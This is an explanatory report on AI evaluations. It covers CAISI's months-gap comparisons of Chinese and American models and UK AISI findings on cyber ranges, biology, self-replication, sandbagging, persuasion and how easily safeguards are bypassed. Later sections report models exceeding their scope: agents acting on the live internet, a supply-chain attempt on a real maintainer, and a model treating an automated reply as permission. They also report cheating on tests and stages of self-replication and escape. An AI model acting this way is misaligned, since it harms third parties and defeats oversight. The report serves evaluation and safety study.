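This is a serious drawback if governments use the benchmark to judge how dangerous AI is. The OECD argues that where AI has not reached level 5, officials can weigh fears about AGI against evidence instead of speculation. But breaking into a hospital's computer network doesn't require physical dexterity. If a government waited for AI to reach level 5 on every scale, AI could by then have been capable of serious harm for years.

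## How does the US government measure the gap between models?

CAISI, the American testing centre, compares AI models and expresses the gap in months. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of tests.

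President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. DeepSeek V4 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it, so CAISI could test it on its own cloud servers without DeepSeek's help.

### What CAISI tested

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains and compared V4 with three American models:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
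|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No result |
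| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| All five | Ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

The cyber benchmark has 285 challenges in which the model breaks into deliberately vulnerable software. In SWE-Bench Verified, which has known flaws, the model repairs real public code. In PortBench, it rewrites a small program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. The science questions go up to PhD level, and the maths problems come from contests for strong secondary-school students.

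Only PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were held out. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are "semi-private", which means that a few outside organisations may have seen them.

### From right and wrong answers to an ability score

CAISI could have averaged each model's percentages. But its trend chart covers 35 models that have not all taken the same tests, and a plain average ignores how hard each test is. So it used an approach based on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students. Each model is a student and each benchmark task is an exam question. From the table of right and wrong answers, CAISI estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. The chance that a model solves a task is

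*P* = σ(*θ* − *δ*)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, because σ(0) = 0.5. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one two units above succeeds 88% of the time.

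The odds of success, *P*/(1 − *P*), equal e^(*θ* − *δ*), where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds. The ratio depends only on the difference in ability, so one number can describe the gap between the models.

CAISI converts ability into points, much like chess ratings, so that every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, which multiplies the odds by

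3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On a task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 58% of the time. CAISI later described the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points, which makes the odds ratio about 14 and still gives 93% in the first example.

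The percentages in the table look closer than this because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 solves one task 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, for an average of 50%. With odds of success 12.5 times as high on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve the first almost always and the second about 40% of the time, for an average of about 70%.

The formula also assumes that a model has one level of ability for everything, which fits V4 badly. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on FrontierScience (79%) and PortBench (78%). If a single ability explained the results, V4's two scores should also have been close, but they were 74% and 44%. CAISI chose this version of the theory because it is simple and predicts results well, but it may predict most models' results well and still describe V4 poorly.

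### How the scores became eight months

CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits one straight line through the record-setting American models and another through the Chinese ones. A Chinese model's lag is the time since American models reached the same level. V4's closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025.

Chance variation in the test results makes little difference to that figure. V4's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, which is less than a month of progress for American models. They were gaining at least 33 points a month, since Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 and scored about 200 points more than V4. But the margin of error doesn't cover the choice of tests, which matters much more.

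In the benchmark results DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. CAISI's maths and science results were consistent with this, with V4 beating Opus 4.6 on four of the five tests. But V4 fell well behind on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported: the cyber challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

A developer can choose tests that favor its model and train for well-known ones. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 points on the non-public PortBench. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so would a weakness at PortBench's longer task of rewriting a whole program.

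The match with GPT-5 is also looser than it sounds. CAISI had tested GPT-5 in 2025, and V4 did better on all four benchmarks for which CAISI listed both models' scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-5, tested in 2025 | DeepSeek V4, tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |

CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations. If it didn't, V4 must have done worse than GPT-5 on other tests, because the two ended up level overall.

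A lag in months also gives only the age of the American model that V4 matches. It does not predict that China will match GPT-5.5 in another eight months. The lag is smallest when a Chinese model comes out, and it grows every month until a better Chinese model replaces it. The May chart included only publicly released models, so the true gap would be larger if an American company was holding back a stronger one.

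### Objections to the evaluation

Critics complained that outsiders can't reproduce results from closed tests, and that V4 did worst on those, according to takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026). The article's example of a closed test is the cyber benchmark, which CAISI describes as public. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on that benchmark, compared with 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, so closed tests don't explain the whole gap.

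The opposite complaint is stronger, because seven of the nine benchmarks were public and developers could have trained on them. The security company Irregular found that a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. More private tests would make the estimate more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. CAISI could reduce that problem by letting an independent body run its private tests, and it has promised a detailed description of PortBench.

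V4's cyber score has a different weakness, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 challenges and used the item response model to estimate its results on the rest. The estimate is based on how V4 did on the challenges it tried and on how difficult the others were for other models. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it adds no evidence about V4 beyond the challenges it attempted. CAISI did not report how many it attempted or give a margin of error for the score. These omissions matter because cyber is one-fifth of the evaluation and rests on this single current benchmark.

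No weighting of the domains suits everybody, so the equal weighting is hard to defend or attack. Each domain counts for a fifth, which gives ARC-AGI-2 alone as much weight as all three maths tests together. A bank choosing a model to maintain its software has little reason to care about ARC-AGI-2's coloured grids. A buyer who needs help with scientific questions would find V4 about level with Opus 4.6, while one who needs an agent to rewrite programs would find it much further behind. The table of separate scores is more useful to both buyers than the overall estimate of an eight-month gap.

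In response to the suspicion that it had picked tests to make V4 look bad, CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks because of their results. That is a good safeguard, although CAISI doesn't say when it made the commitment or where it recorded it. The commitment also doesn't cover the chart that compares DeepSeek's tests with CAISI's, because the CAISI half includes only benchmarks on which V4 lagged. The eight-month estimate, however, used the full suite.

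CAISI also took steps to test V4 fairly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. All the models had the same tools and the same limits on how much text they could process.

### The cost comparison

CAISI compared V4's cost only with that of GPT-5.4 mini. It excluded the other American models because they did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per unit of text. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Counting only tasks that both models solved, V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

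The critics called this method convenient. Comparing prices between models of similar ability is reasonable, and the two models' overall scores, 800 and 749, are close. But excluding expensive American models also removes the comparisons in which V4 would have saved a customer the most. For example, V4 answers science questions about as well as Opus 4.6, but a company that now pays for Opus 4.6 to answer them could not learn from this comparison how much it would save by switching.

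List prices are also a poor guide to what a model costs to run. V4 cost $1.74 per million tokens, or pieces of text, for new input, more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's $0.75. But for input the model had already processed, V4's price was about a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's. An agent that rereads the same files at every step could therefore be cheaper to run on V4.

### The 2025 evaluations and "American AI dominates"

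CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, covered three models: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced that the models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI used 19 benchmarks and found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. The announcement did not express the gap in months.

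In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results supported his claim of dominance in cybersecurity but not in every area. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89%, and the best American model scored only about one point higher.

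In December, CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model to date but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, a cyber test. On CVE-Bench, another cyber test, the improvement was more than modest, with Kimi K2 scoring 50.5% and V3.1 36.7%. Kimi K2 also beat GPT-5 on one maths test, by 93% to 92%, but stayed behind the leading American models on long cyber and software tasks.

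Lutnick's department oversees CAISI, so readers have a reason to check whether its findings suit the government. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the centre probably has a political agenda. But political pressure pushes in both directions, because a large gap supports the claim that American AI dominates, while a small one supports restricting Chinese models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* recounted that officials were reportedly debating such restrictions in July 2026, when CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months.

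CAISI's later findings are some evidence of independence. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. Seven months later it reported that V4 was usually cheaper, which contradicted its earlier message. It has also reported smaller gaps in cyber capabilities since then.

### CAISI's findings since May 2026

CAISI has published assessments of three more Chinese models. The publication halt that Transformer reported had ended, at least for Chinese models, by July 17, when CAISI (2026) released its findings on Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

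GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability fell between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6 and no better than DeepSeek V4.

The estimated gap has shrunk by two months since May, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a different set of tests. It lists all 15 benchmarks behind the overall estimate, and ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, is not among them. Removing it could have narrowed the gap without any Chinese progress. CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai for the maths tests, without which scores were 5–10% lower, so small choices by the tester can matter as much as the difference between two models.

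The assessment also found that the gap in security had narrowed. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. None of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

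The second assessment, conducted jointly with the British institute, covered only the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

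Testers placed K3 on the cyber trend chart using that benchmark alone, so its position is much less certain than other models'. GLM-5.2's score also differs by 3 points from the 21% CAISI had reported for it on the same benchmark earlier that month. If a different set-up or chance can move one model's score that much, an 8-point lead is real, but its exact size is uncertain.

CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on September 17. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and, according to The Straits Times, put it about four months behind leading American systems.

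### Other estimates of the gap

Other organisations have produced figures from about two months to a year, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's tests, as CAISI reads them | DeepSeek V4 with American models, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 with American models, five domains | About 8 months |
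| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, cyber | About 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 with the closed frontier, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 with American models, cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models with the best models of any kind, general ability | About 4 months |

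Epoch AI estimates the lag for open models from any country, so an American open model can shorten it even if nothing changes in China. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks, so it isn't a measure of cyber ability either.

UK AISI found that GLM-5.2's lag depended on the kind of test. The model matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short cyber tasks, but only Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, on long simulated attacks. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in cyber seems to have shortened.

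Other estimates rely more on judgement. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts Chinese AI 3 to 12 months behind, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He thought the lag had shrunk but added that "the months are denser now", meaning that AI improves more each month than it used to.

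His remark helps explain a dispute over CAISI's May chart, which shows the gap between the two countries widening over time. The Decoder objected that an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap. The answer depends partly on whether the gap is measured in points or months. If both countries gain 40 points a month and China is eight months behind, the gap is 320 points. If both speed up to 60 points a month, the same eight months becomes 480 points. A widening gap in points can therefore mean that both countries are progressing faster while the lag in months stays the same. The two indexes also use different tests, so their results could differ even if both were accurate.

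By November the two figures had entered political debate. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee (2026) warned that officials could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cyber. A week later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models took effect. These claims are compatible because the first is about current cyber capabilities and the second is about where Chinese AI in general may be heading.

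For a security agency, open-weight models' lag in cyber capabilities matters most, because it limits how long defenders have before attackers can download a similar tool. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the four months between the two models match CAISI's estimate.

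## What has the UK's testing institute found that AI can and cannot do?

CAISI's estimates in months compare one model with another, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) more often compares models with trained people. For two years AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It released its first public summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025.

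By then the best models were beating PhD-level scientists on written questions about laboratory work. They rarely got far into a realistic attack on a computer network, but that finding was out of date within four months.

AISI left models and companies unnamed in its results because it wanted to show trends. Testers usually gave each model ten attempts at a task, and most charts track the best result so far. Some early scores are probably too high because AISI tested later versions of certain older models but plotted the scores at the original release dates. The real rise may therefore have been steeper than the charts suggest.

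### Cyber security

AISI's simplest cyber tests are self-contained puzzles. The model must find a weakness in a program or website and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. AISI grades each puzzle by the experience a person would need to solve it, from a technical non-expert to a specialist with at least ten years in the field.

The best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

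The human comparison is rough. A score of 50% on apprentice tasks doesn't mean that a model is as good as half of all apprentices, because "apprentice" describes the tasks, not a group of people who took the same test. AISI also defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years' experience in its glossary, but as someone with less than one year's experience in its summary.

The scores also depend on elicitation, which includes the tools and instructions testers give a model. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving these for one leading model, and its success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best set-up reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing that the ordinary one needed. An attacker who spent longer on elicitation than AISI's testers could therefore get better performance from a model than AISI reported.

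### Biology and chemistry

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models passed the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best one scored 60% higher than they did in relative terms. This implies a score of about 61%, or 23 percentage points above the experts.

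The models' lead over experts was larger on questions about why an experiment had gone wrong. In biology, experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, which implies a score of roughly 83%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at advising beginners based on photographs, such as one of a contaminated dish.

AISI then asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Automatic graders scored the protocols out of 10, and a score below 5 meant an essential part was missing. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024, and laboratory staff confirmed that some could be carried out.

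Models helped beginners as well. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, that odds ratio would mean a 54% success rate for the group with the model, or 41% to 66% across the confidence interval.

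Most of these results concern written work, and another AI model did much of the grading. There is less evidence from laboratories. AISI reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. But the keenest participants may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully.

Models also failed at some longer design jobs. They could search databases for the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, even without being told which sequences to look for. But they struggled to put the sequences together in the right order.

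### Working alone and self-replication

AISI measured autonomy using software tasks that experts thought would take a person at least an hour. The best models completed fewer than 5% of them in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025.

A separate set of tests covers self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers without permission. AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, splits this into four stages. The model has to obtain its own weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new machine and keep running there. Individual tasks include passing an identity check at a financial service and buying time on a cloud computer.

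On 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models had passed 60%.

AISI judged that models were unlikely to escape in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would need every stage to work in sequence without anyone noticing. The 60% average is not a model's chance of escaping. Even if a model succeeded 60% of the time at each of the four stages, and its failures were independent, it would get through all four only about 13% of the time. In practice, models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the two later stages, so the average overstates their chances at those later stages.

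AISI also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Models could sandbag when testers told them to, but an automatic search of more than 2,700 test transcripts found no model that reasoned openly about doing so on its own initiative. The search could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its intention.

### Influence on people

In AISI's persuasion study, people gave their views on a political issue, discussed it with a model and then gave their views again. Researchers measured how far those views moved compared with a control group's. Larger models moved people's views further. Training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger, and small open models trained this way could rival much larger ones.

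More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. The instruction that increased persuasion most told the model to fill the conversation with facts, and it substantially reduced the share of the model's claims that were true.

AISI found a much milder effect when people used chatbots to look things up. In its survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research the 2024 general election in the week before the vote. In randomised trials, people who asked a chatbot about political issues learned about as much as people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. AISI notes that other studies have found otherwise.

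These results are compatible because the first study measured what happens when someone instructs a model to change people's minds, as a campaign could, while the trials measured what happened when people asked their own questions.

The report also covers emotional reliance on AI. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. When a companion chatbot went offline, hourly posts on an online forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many described anxiety or lost sleep. People who join such a forum are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users are, so the posts don't show how common dependence is.

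### How much do safeguards hold back?

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful answers. AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, though this is getting harder in some areas. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

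More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concluded that protection depended mainly on how much effort a company put into it.

Safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove, because users control the software. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

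### Fitting a trend to cyber results

AISI planned regular editions of the Trends Report but had not listed a second one by late November 2026. It has published later results separately. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete is the easiest measure to follow from year to year.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains that AISI, like METR, compares a model's success on each task with the time an expert would need. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model may process up to 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success.

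AISI then takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

Here *H* is the horizon after *t* months, *H*₀ is the horizon at the start and *D* is the doubling time. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

log₂ *H* = log₂ *H*₀ + *t*/*D*

The slope is 1/*D*, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which would make horizons about 2.8 times as long after a year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, which would make them nearly six times as long. The February fit starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, whereas the chart in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023. Leaving out the slower early years probably explains part of the change.

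A few new models can change such an estimate because only a handful of models set records. Suppose four record-setting models come out four months apart, with horizons of 10, 14, 20 and 28 minutes. Their horizons double every eight months, so a fifth model after another four months should reach 40 minutes. If it reaches 160 minutes instead, a new line through all five points has a doubling time of about 4.4 months, just over half the earlier estimate. The newest result has a lot of influence because points at the ends of a line affect its slope most.

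AISI checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that no single model in the data produced the trend, but the check could not show whether the next model would follow the trend.

The next two models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did not fit these trends. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5, which had a time horizon of 16 minutes. By then, the slower trend would have raised the horizon to just under half an hour and the faster one to about 40 minutes. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

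AISI knows that both models beat the trends, but it can't say by how much, because estimating an 80% horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and its longest task takes 12 hours. Six tasks are also a small sample, and AISI had timed few people on them. In May, it said it was unclear whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

The token limit makes the figures comparable over time but keeps them low. AISI's tests on simulated networks allow up to 100 million tokens, 40 times that limit. Newer models benefit more from a larger allowance, so the limit affects the apparent speed of progress as well as the scores.

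METR's results on software tasks support the faster estimate. AISI calculates that they imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR uses different tasks, so the acceleration is unlikely to come from an oddity in AISI's tasks.

### The Last Ones

A real attacker has to link many small successes. AISI tests this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent works alone for many hours. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database.

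The full attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, exploit weak software, steal login details, move from machine to machine, and take a program apart to see how it works. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step of the test. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10, so the seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

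The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks defensive tools that companies often have. An agent is also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the test could not establish whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. The new version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that range before. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial machinery.

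### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it.

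Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, including automatic protection on individual machines. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The agent had to take administrative control of the research part of the network.

| Reported | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
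| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

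Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74% (95% confidence interval), but even that is far higher than any rate AISI had reported on its easier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure in Engadget's headline. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

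The test was easier than AISI had intended because a mistake in the router settings let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into outer machines. They still had no login details. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and no security team was watching for intruders. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

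Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders in the simulation is a good reason to doubt that the result applies to a bank with a round-the-clock security team, but a much weaker one for a small firm without such a team.

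### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In the range tests, AISI tells a model to attack and measures whether it can. The tests don't measure the model's tendency to attack without being told to, which can differ greatly from its ability to do so.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, when some agents began acting on the live internet. In 10 runs they targeted real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. The institute's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, counts 19 unsanctioned actions. That number is higher than 10 probably because one run can include several actions.

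In the most serious case, Mythos 5 set out to solve its puzzle through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. It opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to win over the maintainer of a real project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. It is unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

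In September AISI published results from testing this tendency in a simulation, where no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks on software outside the scope of its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

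Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relies on an agent to ask before doing something risky would need to make sure the agent does not treat a vague answer as approval.

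The 29.2% figure depends on how skilful a model is as well as how often it tries to attack, because only completed attacks count. Skill doesn't explain everything, though. Astra also used fake identities and other unsanctioned methods more often than the older models, and GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in the September test, even though it had enough skill to finish The Last Ones when AISI told it to attack.

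The rate doesn't predict how often Astra would attack in ordinary use either. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour, and the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. From the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thought it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret because, although one success proves that a model can do something, no number of clean runs proves that it never will. Testers need about 299 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and at that rate a company that gave an agent 10,000 jobs a day would still have 100 incidents daily. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

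A model's tendencies can also distort measurements of its ability. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so testers have to read the transcripts as well as count the flags.

AISI found that information from past incidents helped it design tests of behaviour, and it believes it can expand this approach considerably. But the approach works best for kinds of failure that people have already seen. AISI calls how to spot new kinds before they happen "an urgent and open technical question".

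## How well do test results predict performance in use?

A test score predicts performance in use only if the tasks, scoring and conditions of the test resemble the real work. Evaluators call this external validity. They also ask whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, which they call construct validity. Well-known tests have failed in both ways, and some errors raise scores while others lower them.

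### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

For about 18 months, AI companies used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a fault that someone reported and fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives the report and the code but not the tests that check its repair. To pass, it must fix the fault without breaking anything that worked before.

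Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task.

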